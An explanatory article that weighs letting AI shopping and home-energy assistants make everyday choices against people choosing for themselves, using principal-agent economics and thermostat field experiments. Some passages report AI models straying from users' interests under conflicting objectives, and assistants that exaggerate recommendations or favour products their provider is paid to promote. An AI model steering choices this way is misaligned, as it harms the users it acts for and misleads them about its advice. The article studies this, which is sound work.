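# Efficiency of delegating everyday choices to AI assistants compared with deciding for oneself

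## What is being compared when an assistant chooses instead of its user?

Delegating an everyday choice to an AI assistant means letting software recommend or make a decision that a person would otherwise make alone, such as when to charge an electric car, how warm to keep the house overnight or which coffee to reorder. The software ranges from a scheduling algorithm inside a thermostat to an agent built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Delegating is efficient when it leaves the person better off than deciding alone, after accounting for the time it takes, the fees and any mistakes.

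An everyday choice comes up often, has low stakes each time, and is mostly reversible. A weekly grocery order fits this definition well. Someone who gets the wrong coffee loses a few dollars, drinks worse coffee for a week, and can correct the next order. Choosing an insurance plan or an investment fund fits less well because a mistake can last a year or more and cost far more, although people make these choices repeatedly and can usually switch later. Buying a house falls outside the definition.

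### Advice, approval and full delegation

When an assistant only advises a household that orders about thirty grocery items a week, the user still decides what to buy. The assistant might point out that the store-brand pasta is cheaper per kilo, or that the milk will run out by Thursday, and the user then fills the basket and pays.

Under approval, the assistant fills the basket, picks a delivery slot and shows the shopper the order with its total. It places the order only after the shopper agrees. This is the clearest example of a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must review or approve a choice before it takes effect.

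Under full delegation, the shopper sets limits beforehand (say $150 a week, no pork, no substituting a different product) and the assistant orders the groceries without asking for approval. The shopper can cancel the order or return an item, but only after the assistant has acted.

Whether a user is approving choices or fully delegating them depends as much on the user as on the software. A shopper who taps "approve" every Sunday without reading the list has in effect fully delegated the shopping, without setting any limits.

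### What consumer agents can do at the end of 2026

Consumer agents usually need the user's approval before they spend money. OpenAI offers personal agents in ChatGPT called Dots, which keep working after the user closes the app. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes how, for purchases, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users eventually "to be able to delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within spending limits, product categories or time periods.

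Meta's agent, Muse, released in September 2026, can compare products while the app is closed and reorder from some shops. However, GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that the shopper must approve each purchase separately, even after connecting the store and saving a card. Some narrower products allow full delegation. *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature* (Godwin, 2026) explains that Alexa can track an item's price and buy it automatically when it goes on sale.

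Some companies block or restrict these agents. Amazon blocked Muse almost immediately, Steele notes, and United Airlines has restricted agents' access to its site. An agent can't compare prices on a site it can't access, so its value depends partly on companies' decisions, which neither the user nor the agent's provider controls.

Muse was at the top of Apple's App Store two weeks after its launch, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. Yet most consumers do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to Sataua (2026) in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*. Both can be true if people want help searching but prefer to keep control of payment, which is roughly what approval lets them do.

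Dots and Muse are too new for there to be much evidence on whether their users gain. Much of the evidence on delegation comes from older, simpler algorithms that run thermostats, schedule car charging and manage investment accounts. Researchers have had time to study these in field experiments, which randomly assign people to different conditions in their ordinary lives, with results measured in kilowatt-hours and dollars. Those results apply only partly to a grocery agent, because it picks among thousands of products for people who may never have put their tastes into words, while a thermostat controls one number.

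### A definition of efficiency

*The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, calls the demand for agents "derived demand" because people use them to get a result in the market. It gives two main reasons for using one. The agent may choose better than the person would, because it has more information or fewer mental limits. Or it may choose about as well, possibly even worse, with a small fraction of the effort. Measuring only the quality of the choice misses the second reason.

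A fuller measure subtracts what it took to get the outcome:

*N* = *V* − *A* − *F* − *I* − *E*

Here *N* is the net value to the user, and *V* is the value of the outcome minus the price of the goods. *A* is the time and mental effort the user spends making or reviewing the choice, *F* is fees, and *I* is the time and effort of giving instructions. *E* is the expected loss from errors, calculated by multiplying the chance of each mistake by the loss from living with it or correcting it. The same formula applies to a person who decides alone, but *F* and *I* are zero and *A* is usually much larger. The arrangement with the higher *N* is more efficient.

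Counting each loss only once takes some care. A brand the shopper likes slightly less lowers *V*, whereas getting twelve kilos of onions instead of twelve onions belongs in *E*.

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) uses a similar subtraction in a formal model. The user receives the payoff from the action taken, minus a cost that depends on the messages exchanged with the AI and is zero if no conversation starts. Communication should be a separate term because people cannot spell out everything they want. Shahidi and colleagues contrast someone selling a house, who mostly has to state a trade-off between price and speed, with a buyer, who may care about dozens of things. A grocery order is a small purchase, but it is similar to the house buyer's problem because it can include thirty items, each with a brand, a size, a price and sometimes a preferred ripeness.

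### An account with numbers

Suppose the shopper values an hour at $18, or 30 cents a minute, and spends 40 minutes on the weekly order. With full delegation, the assistant makes slightly worse choices, worth $3 less to the household each week. It also makes a real mistake in one order out of ten, which costs $20. The fee is $20 a month, all of it counted as a grocery expense. This is the price of the cheapest ChatGPT plan that *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) lists as including Dots. The other figures are invented.

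| Per week | Shopper orders alone | Assistant orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the groceries above their price (*V*) | $30.00 | $27.00 |
| Attention (*A*) | −$12.00 (40 minutes) | −$0.60 (2 minutes) |
| Fee (*F*) | $0 | −$4.62 |
| Instructions (*I*) | $0 | −$0.90 (3 minutes) |
| Expected errors (*E*) | −$1.00 | −$2.00 |
| Net value (*N*) | $17.00 | $18.88 |

The assistant picks worse groceries, makes costlier mistakes, charges a fee and still comes out $1.88 ahead, because it saves 35 minutes.

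That lead disappears if the shopper values an hour at less than about $15, or less than about $7 if the assistant is free. It also disappears if one order in five has mistakes, so the success rate of shopping agents matters a great deal. For someone who enjoys planning meals, part of those 40 minutes shouldn't count as time lost.

The result depends mostly on what the shopper would otherwise have done. If repeating last week's basket takes 15 minutes and serves the household just as well, ordering alone is worth $24.50, while even a free assistant is worth $23.50. The fair comparison is with the person's actual habits, because comparing an assistant with a careful shopper who studies every shelf will overstate the time it saves and understate its relative quality.

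Sometimes the user would otherwise do nothing. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to take on tasks that people would not have attempted, since software can keep watching and retrying at very little cost. In the case of the television refund, few people check the price of a set they already own, so the alternative to the Dot's refund request is usually no request. A modest chance of getting $300 back can justify spending a minute approving the request.

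### How studies decide that a choice was better

The table simply assumes *V*. In real life nobody can read it off directly, so researchers put something measurable in its place.

For car charging, the benefit of delegating can be measured as the money saved for the same service. A car that needs 30 kilowatt-hours by seven in the morning gets the same 30 whether it charges at dinner time or at three at night, so hardly anyone would dispute that a lower bill is a gain. But a driver who has to leave at midnight with a half-empty battery has received a different service. Similarly, a thermostat that saves money by letting the bedroom go cold makes the user less comfortable.

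A stricter test is whether the chooser avoided an option that is worse in every respect. If two insurance plans cover the same doctors and treatments, but one costs more whether its holder stays healthy or falls ill, economists call the more expensive plan "dominated". No taste or attitude to risk can justify choosing it, so researchers can count such mistakes without knowing the person's preferences. But few televisions, for example, are worse than a rival in every respect, and an assistant that never picks a dominated option may still choose badly among the rest. Researchers may also overlook something the buyer cares about, such as a responsive helpline, and count a reasonable choice as a mistake.

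Where tastes differ, researchers can instead measure how often an assistant's choice matches the user's own. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) uses this measure to compare two AI agents, one that learns from a person's choices and one that works from the person's written instructions. The measure captures preference error, the gap between what the user wants and what the assistant takes the user to want. However, it treats the user as infallible. It gives full marks to an assistant that copies a shopper's habit of overpaying for batteries and takes points from one that finds the same batteries for less. It therefore can't show an assistant choosing better than its user, which is much of what people hope to get from one.

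Expert judgement has the opposite weakness, because the expert knows the product but usually knows much less about the person. A financial adviser can say with some authority that the lower-fee fund is the better buy when two funds have identical holdings, because nearly every investor wants higher returns after fees. But a nutritionist can mark down a grocery basket that the household would happily eat.

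User satisfaction seems simpler to measure, though the result depends a good deal on when users are asked. Immorlica and colleagues separate perceived helpfulness, which the user judges during the conversation, from realised helpfulness, which shows up only after the user has acted. An AI tuned to score well on perceived helpfulness may play up a product's surprising features, good or bad, because that makes its advice convincing. In their numerical example, a rational user gains nothing from such an AI even though all the information it provides is accurate. They suggest collecting ratings in hindsight as one possible remedy. These ratings help, but a user who is content with the coffee the assistant chose still can't tell whether they would have preferred one it passed over, because they haven't tasted it.

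People are also poor judges of which assistant serves them better. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 82% of participants delegated their choice to the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Among participants for whom one agent was more accurate, only 56% picked that agent, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

Each of these measures is at best a proxy for *V*. An assistant can do worse than its user on any of them and still do better on *N*, as the assistant in the table does.

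### Why an agent's purchase does not reveal a gain

Economists often infer how much people value things from what they buy. If a shopper picks a $9 coffee over a $7 one, the shopper presumably thinks the difference is worth at least $2. This inference, known as revealed preference, works because the person who chooses the coffee also drinks it, so it no longer holds when an agent chooses for the shopper.

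In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) study income tax in a model where an AI agent influences how much a person works and the government sees only the resulting income. The agent ranks options by *Û* + *b*, where *Û* is its estimate of the user's welfare and *b* is anything else that affects the ranking, such as the aims of the platform that runs the agent. They prove that two economies can have the same incomes and the same responses to a tax change, even though the change affects people's welfare differently.

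The same argument applies to groceries. Suppose assistants buy the $9 coffee for three households, and the three receipts are identical. The first household loves the coffee, and its assistant knew that. The second had bought it once for a guest, and its assistant mistook that purchase for a lasting taste. The third got it because of a conflict of interest, since the coffee's maker had paid the assistant's provider for placement.

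The response to a price rise is hard to interpret when an assistant does the shopping. A shopper choosing alone buys coffee until another bag is no longer worth its price, so buying slightly less leaves the shopper barely worse off. If an assistant buys more than that, a price rise that makes it order less partly corrects the overbuying.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which five AI models chose among work schedules, each displayed with a score. When told to serve the user faithfully, the models always picked the highest-scoring schedule. When given conflicting objectives, Claude mostly kept to the best schedule, while GLM mostly shifted towards lower incomes and GPT-mini towards higher ones. Knowing only that an AI made the choice therefore gives little indication of which way it may have strayed. The perfect result under faithful instructions is also weaker evidence about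 everyday choices such as groceries, which don't come with scores. The models' rankings agreed with the intended one much less when they received a formula instead of scores, and hardly at all when they received only the facts about each schedule.

Their model assumes that people choose for themselves without error or effort, so a person who chooses directly always does at least as well as the agent would with the same options. The 40-minute grocery order involves both error and effort. The model therefore cannot show whether delegating was worthwhile, though it does explain why outsiders cannot infer a gain from a purchase.

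Approval restores only some of the lost information. If the shopper read the proposed basket, a tap on the button shows that they preferred it to the bother of editing or cancelling it. GeekRadar points out that an order can have the right price but the wrong shoe size. The tap also reveals nothing about products the assistant never showed. Full delegation reveals even less, since a household may keep the $9 coffee only because returning it isn't worth the trip. To find out whether the household gained, a researcher could let it choose from the same shelf, with time to look. Or the researcher could randomly assign households to order with or without the assistant, then compare what they ate, what they paid and how long it took them.

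## When does economic theory favour handing a choice over?

Economists treat delegation as a "principal-agent problem". The principal is the person who lives with the outcome (here the user), and the agent is whoever acts for that person (here the assistant). The agent usually knows more about the options or has more time to study them. But it may favour a different result from the one the principal wants, and the principal can't easily check. Economists developed most of this theory for bosses and employees, and parts of it don't apply well to software.

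### Who really decides?

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who can overrule any proposal but knows nothing about the alternatives does best to approve it, because another choice might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority. A shopper who approves a basket without reading it is in the same position, and may be right to approve it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI in companies, where a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal authority.

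Their model puts a value on the final say. Suppose the best of several kettles is worth $10 to the user above its price. The user has a 20% chance of working out which one it is, and the assistant has a 90% chance. The assistant's favourite kettle gives the user, on average, 80% of the full benefit. (These figures are invented.) A user who keeps the final say gets $10 when they know the best kettle and otherwise accepts whatever the assistant has found:

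0.2 × $10 + 0.8 × 0.9 × $8 = $7.76

If the assistant decides, the user's own knowledge helps only when the assistant has found nothing:

0.9 × $8 + 0.1 × 0.2 × $10 = $7.40

Having the final say is worth an average of 36 cents to the user, because it gains them $2 in the 18% of cases where both they and the assistant know the options, and nothing otherwise. A user who does no research gets $7.20 with or without the final say. Research adds at most 56 cents to that, so for someone who values their time at 30 cents a minute, it is worthwhile only if it takes less than two minutes.

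In this model the right to overrule never hurts the user directly, so there must be some other reason to give it up. Aghion and Tirole's main reason is that employees who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. Another is that employees value autonomy and will accept lower pay for it. Neither reason applies well to a shopping agent, which searches just as many shops even if its user might cancel the order.

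Their remarks on attention apply much better here. A project's financial return doesn't include the boss's time, so they argue that projects the boss keeps should have to earn a higher return than projects the boss delegates. They also expect a boss to delegate when the boss cares little about the decision or can trust the agent.

Under an intermediate arrangement called "contingent delegation", the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the action at a cost. The principal then reverses only the mistakes that cost more than reversing them. If returning a kettle takes a trip worth $4 of the user's time, the user keeps a kettle that is $2 worse than the best one but returns one that is $9 worse. Fully delegating grocery shopping works the same way when the user can return items.

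### Choosing alone, taking advice or delegating

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the user either knows the best option or knows nothing, whereas the standard model of advice allows for partial knowledge. For example, suppose a shop sells coffee at every price from $5 to $15 a bag. One bag suits the household best, and before doing any research the shopper considers every price equally likely to be the best. On a scale from 0 to 1, a $1 difference in price is a distance of 0.1. The shopper's loss is the square of the distance between the bag they get and the best one, so a $2 miss is four times as bad as a $1 miss.

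The assistant knows which bag is best, but it has a bias *b* towards more expensive coffee, perhaps because its provider earns a commission. With *b* = 0.1, it always aims for a bag that costs $1 more than the best one.

A household that chooses without information does best to buy the $10 bag, in the middle of the range, and its average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates the choice fully, it always gets a bag that costs $1 too much, so its loss is *b*², or 0.010.

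Advice is more complicated than delegation because the shopper can adjust for the assistant's bias. Suppose the assistant recommends an $11 bag, and the shopper, who knows about the commission, subtracts a dollar. An assistant that anticipated this would recommend a $12 bag, the shopper would subtract two dollars, and eventually the exact figures would mean nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves that a strategic adviser with such a bias reveals only which of several ranges the true value falls in.

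For *b* = 0.1 there can be two intervals. The assistant reports whether the best bag costs less or more than $8, and the shopper buys at the middle of the reported range, $6.50 or $11.50. The boundary has to be at $8 because, when the best bag costs exactly that much, the assistant's target is $9, which is $2.50 from either purchase, so it gains nothing by misreporting. The intervals have widths of 0.3 and 0.7, so the average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

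In general, each interval must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. With *n* intervals, the narrowest has a width of (1 − 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b*)/*n*. That width has to be positive, so the most informative advice uses the largest whole number *n* for which 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is below 1. The average loss is then

1/(12*n*²) + *b*²(*n*² − 1)/3

The 1/(12*n*²) term in this formula is the loss the shopper would suffer if the intervals were all the same width, and the rest is the extra loss that arises because the bias makes them uneven. Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, use the formula to study how much employers should reveal about their staff's potential.

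| Bias *b* | Intervals *n* | Full delegation | Strategic advice | Choosing uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (10 cents) | 7 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 ($1) | 2 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 ($2) | 2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 ($3) | 1 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At *b* = 0.3 the advice can have only one interval, so it contains no information. The shopper does better choosing the $10 bag alone than delegating. Delegation breaks even at a bias of about 0.289, or $2.89 a bag.

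Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the coffee example, with two or more intervals, (*n*² − 1)/3 is at least 1, so the second term of the formula above is alone at least *b*², the whole loss from delegation. Delegation is therefore better whenever strategic advice is of any use. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes an exception in which the advice passes through an intermediary with the opposite bias, whose filtering makes it more informative.

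The shopper's uncertainty matters as much as the assistant's bias. Suppose a regular coffee drinker already knows that the best bag costs between $10 and $12. Buying the $11 bag gives an average loss of 0.2²/12, or about 0.003, which is a third of the loss from delegating to the assistant with the $1 bias. Someone new to coffee would still do better to delegate to that assistant, because they are much less sure which bag is best.

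### Why the right to adjust can cost more than the bias

When an adviser's bias is small, a shopper does better by delegating the choice than by taking advice and then deciding. Foerster and Habermacher describe Dessein's result as a trade-off between losing information and losing control. A shopper who keeps the decision can correct the bias on average, but the adviser is vague only because it expects its report to be adjusted. Delegating removes that reason to be vague. The shopper then overpays every time, but the choice reflects more detailed information, which benefits the shopper more than the correction would.

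The case for handing a choice over depends on the shopper giving up the right to adjust it. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) notes that when options lie on a continuous scale, any misalignment with the adviser makes the decision-maker willing to override the recommendation, so a promise always to follow advice isn't credible. Advice can also fail completely, with the adviser learning nothing and the decision-maker ignoring it. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reports a related result by Goltsman and colleagues that a decision-maker who commits in advance to letting an arbitrator decide, based on the expert's report, does strictly better than one who only receives messages through a mediator.

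Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This weakens the case for requiring approval, which is close to a veto. A strategic agent facing a veto has a reason to propose whatever will be accepted, even when its information supports something else.

This argument is weaker in most shops, however, because their products don't form a continuous range. If a shop sells only three coffees, at $5, $10 and $15, and the $10 bag is best for the shopper, an assistant with a target of $11 would still choose the $10 bag. It has no reason to misreport and the shopper has no reason to overrule it, so advice and delegation lead to the same purchase. They lead to different purchases when there are many similar options and the assistant can shift the choice slightly without the shopper noticing.

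Delegation can also be better than advice when the assistant is unbiased, because users make mistakes when they compare products. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an assistant that shows a consumer the two best products and an agent that picks the best one. A consumer comparing the two products can give too much weight to whatever stands out about one of them. Letting the agent pick removes that distortion, but whether consumers end up better off also depends on how firms change their prices in response.

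### Software that exaggerates openly

The model of strategic advice assumes that an adviser predicts how the user will react and makes its report vaguer accordingly. Language models don't seem to do this by default. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers in nearly 40,000 trials. Each model was given the true value, its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent one message.

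The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. In the coffee example, an assistant with a $1 bias would recommend an $11 bag when the best one cost $10. The researchers scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. In theory, a strategic adviser with a bias of 0.12 can score at most 0.18, but the models averaged about 0.82. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made hardly any difference.

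A user who knows the size of such an exaggeration can subtract it and choose the best bag, so delegation loses its advantage over advice. A user who takes the report at face value overpays by $1, the same as under delegation.

Ordinary shoppers may find the subtraction difficult. The simulated receiver in the experiment learned to decode each model from many messages paired with the true values, whereas a shopper rarely finds out which coffee would have been best. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also point out that, in their set-up, the adviser did better against that receiver by being honest than it would have by blurring the message. We can therefore infer little from the results about situations where vagueness benefits the adviser. Some of the models could be strategic when prompted. The strongest one stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages when told how many intervals to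 use.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions, though they may still be misaligned in other ways. A provider can also build a bias into a model that has no strategy of its own.

Sometimes the user misreports their preferences. In an example from Immorlica and colleagues, the user knows their own tastes but not which options exist, while the AI knows the options but has to be told the tastes. The AI's designer has also made it avoid certain results, so a user who knows this may overstate a preference to compensate. For example, if an assistant steers away from unfamiliar brands, a shopper who wants to try some might tell it that only price matters. This might work when the cheap coffees are decent, but if the cheapest one is also the worst, the assistant will buy that.

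### Adding preference error and attention

The assistant in the coffee example knows the household's tastes perfectly. A real one has some preference error. Suppose its estimate of the best bag misses by a typical distance *s*, as often too high as too low. The average loss from delegating is then *b*² + *s*². Let *u*² be the user's own average loss after doing some research, and let *k* be the cost in dollars of missing by the whole length of the scale. The user's attention costs *A*₁ when choosing alone and *A*₂ when delegating. As an illustration, delegation is better when

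*k*(*b*² + *s*²) + *A*₂ < *ku*² + *A*₁

Any fee goes on the left-hand side. Delegating costs less in the following example, which uses invented figures. For coffee, *k* is $24. The shopper reads reviews for ten minutes, which costs $3.00 at 30 cents a minute, and then typically misses by 0.1. The assistant has a bias of 0.1 and a preference error of 0.2, and delegating takes one minute. The assistant's errors cost $1.20 and the shopper's cost 24 cents, but with time included, delegating costs $1.50 and choosing alone costs $3.24.

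If the same shopper buys a coffee machine, each error costs ten times as much, so *k* is $240. With everything else unchanged, delegating costs $12.30 and choosing alone costs $5.40, so the shopper should read the reviews. The two options cost the same when *k* is $67.50.

The inequality assumes that the preference error averages zero. If the assistant also overestimated how much the household likes expensive coffee by 0.2 every time, the two distances would be added before squaring, making the loss 0.3², or 0.09, instead of 0.05. Handing over the coffee order would then cost $2.46, which is still less than $3.24, but most of the advantage would be gone.

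### Delegating one kind of decision or all of them

All of this assumes that the user knows how biased the assistant is. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider that unrealistic for AI systems in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, and treat the agent's qualities as uncertain. Suppose the assistant in the coffee example is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.5. Its average bias is 0.25, below the break-even point of 0.289, but the shopper would still do better alone. Squaring gives the large bias more weight, which brings the average loss to 0.125.

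Herrmann and colleagues judge an agent by its accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its value alignment (how closely its aims match the user's) and its reach (the range of options and problems open to it).

Their simplest example considers only accuracy. It has two possible states, which the user thinks are equally likely. Suppose the price of a kettle will either fall or rise next week. Waiting gains $1 if the price falls and loses $1 if it rises, and buying now does the opposite. A user deciding alone expects to gain nothing on average from either choice.

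The assistant has the same aims as the user and better information. When the price is going to fall, it estimates an 80% chance of a fall, so it expects to gain 60 cents by waiting and lose 60 cents by buying now. When the price is going to rise, it estimates a 90% chance of a rise, so it expects to gain 80 cents by buying now and lose 80 cents by waiting. It makes the right choice in both cases, so the user is certain to gain $1 by delegating.

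Herrmann and colleagues use a theorem that Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 to determine when it makes sense to delegate every possible decision to such an assistant. The user must "totally trust" the assistant, which means that whenever the user learns that the assistant expects at least a certain amount from an option, the user also expects at least that amount. The kettle assistant meets this condition because its beliefs are always closer to the truth than the user's and it is never overconfident.

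An overconfident assistant can fail the test and still be useful. Suppose it always claims to be 90% sure which way the price will go but is right only 60% of the time. On the $1 kettle decision, it still gains the user an average of 20 cents. Now suppose that waiting gains $1 if the price falls but loses $4 if it rises, while buying now gains nothing. When the assistant predicts a fall, it calculates an average gain of 50 cents from waiting, so it waits. But the user loses an average of $1 each time it does this.

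Differences in values make the condition stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a user should hand over every decision only if, after learning what the assistant believes and values, the user would never strictly prefer one action to another without the assistant preferring it too. They call this near-perfect alignment. If the user and assistant disagree about even one pair of actions, a rich enough set of decisions will include a choice between those actions, and the assistant will get it wrong. Greater accuracy on other decisions doesn't help, because the condition has to hold for every decision separately.

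Delegating one kind of decision is much less demanding. In another of their examples, a user can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The user thinks rain is 50% likely and doesn't yet know the ticket's price. The assistant puts the chance at 60% when it is going to rain and 40% when it isn't. At any price, delegating is at least as good as deciding alone. If the ticket costs 50 cents, the assistant buys it only when it will rain, for an average gain of 25 cents, while the user alone would expect to gain nothing. At 90 cents, the assistant turns the ticket down even when its forecast is 60%, although a user who knew that a 60% forecast always means rain would buy it. The user is still no worse off than if they had decided alone, because without the forecast they would have turned it down too.

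A household can therefore reasonably let an assistant reorder coffee but refuse to let it manage all the household's spending, even if the assistant is equally biased in both. For the coffee, the assistant only has to do better than the household on average across the likely orders.

Delegating can be even more worthwhile when the assistant has access to more options than the user, as with the television refund. In a third example, the user and the assistant share the same beliefs and values, and they open boxes with uncertain payoffs only if the average payoff isn't negative. The user has access to three boxes. The assistant has access to the same three and two more, which always pay something. The average gain per box is about $0.67 for the user and $1.90 for the assistant, so the user would still be better off delegating after paying a fee of $1 a box.

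An assistant's access to more options can also do harm, because those options may include worse ones than the user would have faced alone. An assistant that can shop at thousands of unfamiliar websites can find a lower price than its user would, but it can also come across a fraudulent seller.

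## Do small, repeated choices favour the assistant?

Reading reviews for ten minutes makes little sense for a bag of coffee, and some household choices involve far less money. In Ontario, electricity costs most between 11 am and 5 pm on summer weekdays. A household that cools its home in the morning and lets it warm up by a degree or two after 11 might save 25 Canadian cents that day. If it values time at 30 cents a minute, as in the earlier examples but in Canadian dollars, a minute's thought is worth more than the saving, so it makes sense to ignore the price.

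Ignoring a saving of C$0.25 is just as sensible the next day, so the household never collects the C$15 it could save over sixty such days. Across 100,000 households, that comes to C$1.5 million a summer. Software can collect these savings because applying the same rule to one more house on one more day costs almost nothing.

Suppose a choice comes up *n* times a year, and making it well is worth *g* more than following habit. Setting up the assistant costs the user *S* once, and each choice it makes still takes *m* of the user's attention. Leaving fees aside, delegating pays when

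*n* × *g* > *S* + *n* × *m*

In the example, *n* is 60 and *g* is 25 cents. If the set-up takes five minutes, *S* is C$1.50, which the user recovers in six days. The result is much more sensitive to *m*. If the assistant asked for approval every morning and the user took thirty seconds to answer, *m* would be 15 cents, and the approvals would use up C$9 of the C$15 saved. The argument from small stakes therefore mostly supports full delegation.

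### A thermostat that follows the price

Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, tested the idea on owners of Ecobee thermostats in Ontario. More than 90% of households there pay time-of-use prices, which follow a fixed timetable and are higher at busy hours. In 2019 Ecobee, an Ontario company, released a set of features called Eco+. One of them cools the house while electricity is cheaper, then raises the thermostat's setting by 1 to 4 degrees Fahrenheit during the most expensive hours. Users set how much it adjusts the temperature on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 turns it off.

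In August 2019 Ecobee invited a randomly chosen group of customers to use Eco+, by email and phone notification, and did not invite another group. The main analysis covers 2,133 thermostats, 1,319 of them in the invited group. Their owners had earlier agreed to share data with researchers but didn't know about the experiment, so they had no reason to behave differently because of it.

About 80% of the invited households enrolled in Eco+, but only 367 (28% of those invited) activated the price feature. To do so, they had to name their electricity company and confirm that they paid time-of-use prices. Many people skipped those screens or gave up, probably because they didn't know the answers. Most of them could presumably have used the feature, since time-of-use prices are common in Ontario.

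In homes where the feature ran, the air conditioner worked about 44 minutes less between 11 am and 5 pm, a fall of 88%. That saved 1.6 to 2.2 kilowatt-hours a day, worth C$0.22 to C$0.29.

Blonz and colleagues measured discomfort as the gap between the indoor temperature and the household's usual setting for the same weekday and hour in July, before the invitations went out. They counted the gap as zero unless a motion sensor detected someone at home. The gap grew by an average of 0.20 to 0.25 degrees during the expensive hours, so the increase must have been larger when people were home. The extra discomfort was concentrated in homes where someone is usually in during the day. The other two-thirds of the sample saved energy without any increase in discomfort.

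Households overrode their thermostats on about 5% of summer days, and slightly more often when it was above 80 degrees outside. On those days the extra cooling cancelled out the saving. Few people turned the feature off or changed its level. Difficulty with the controls doesn't seem to be the reason, since 1,649 of the 2,133 households overrode their thermostat at least once.

### What 25 cents a day is worth

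If a minute of someone's time is worth 30 cents, the daily saving is worth 44 to 58 seconds of attention. Someone who spent one minute a day adjusting the thermostat by hand would gain only if they valued their time at less than about C$13 to C$17 an hour. They would also have to be at home or have their phone ready at 11 am.

But a person deciding alone doesn't have to do it every day. Ontario's expensive hours are the same every summer weekday, so a household could program the thermostat once. If that took ten minutes, the time would be worth C$3, which the savings from twelve hot weekdays would cover. The owners in the experiment had had programmable thermostats for at least a year and time-of-use prices for longer, yet the feature still eliminated most of their cooling at expensive hours, so few of them can have written such a schedule. The software mainly gave them a prompt at a convenient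 moment and a schedule they didn't have to work out.

The saving also looks good partly because the thermostat was already installed. A household that spent, say, C$200 on one for this purpose alone would need about thirteen summers to recover the cost.

A user can override the feature when the discomfort would outweigh the saving, which limits the loss. If overriding takes ten seconds of the user's time, valued at 5 cents, the feature can leave an attentive user worse off by at most about 5 cents on any afternoon. This limit doesn't apply to an elderly parent who is home all day and can't work the thermostat.

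Much of the benefit goes to people other than the user. Ontario's government planned to install 100,000 smart thermostats in homes for free. Blonz and colleagues estimate that if the same share of people activated the feature, demand between 4 and 5 pm on an average summer day would fall by 8 to 11 megawatts, about a quarter of the capacity of a small power plant built for peak demand.

### Smart thermostats that saved no energy

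An earlier generation of smart thermostats did much worse. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,385 California households recruited in 2012 and 2013. The researchers offered a randomly chosen half of them a free, professionally installed smart thermostat and tracked all the households' energy use over 18 months. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. The thermostats cut electricity use by an estimated 0.09% and raised gas use by an estimated 1.70%, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

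Records from 372 of the thermostats suggest why. Users overrode their own schedules nearly 1.7 times a day, usually switching to a setting that used more energy. Among users who chose efficient settings, the researchers could reproduce the savings the engineers had predicted. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, because people who choose efficient settings may use less energy anyway.

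The difference between the two experiments comes partly from prices. The Californian households paid the same price at all hours, so moving some cooling from the afternoon to the morning would have saved them nothing. They could cut their bills only by heating or cooling less, which is often less comfortable.

The software also did much less for them. Users had to write the schedule and choose the temperatures themselves, which took most of the attention the task required. The thermostat carried out the schedule, learned how quickly the house warmed up or cooled down, and showed how the user's settings compared with those of similar households. If a user made a temporary change that saved energy, the thermostat offered to make it permanent. An Ecobee owner, by contrast, picked one number from 1 to 5 (or left it at the default of 4), and the software worked out the rest.

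The override rates, 1.7 times a day against 5% of days, exaggerate the contrast because the two studies counted overrides differently. Blonz and colleagues counted only the days when someone turned the temperature down during expensive hours in summer, and they left out thermostats already on a manual setting at 10 am. Brandon and colleagues counted changes at any hour, from July into January.

### Is an override a mistake?

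Brandon and colleagues blame overrides for the missing savings. That is reasonable if the goal is to use less energy, but people heat their homes to be warm. A family that gets home early on a cold evening and turns up the heating is correcting a preference error in a schedule that assumed an empty house.

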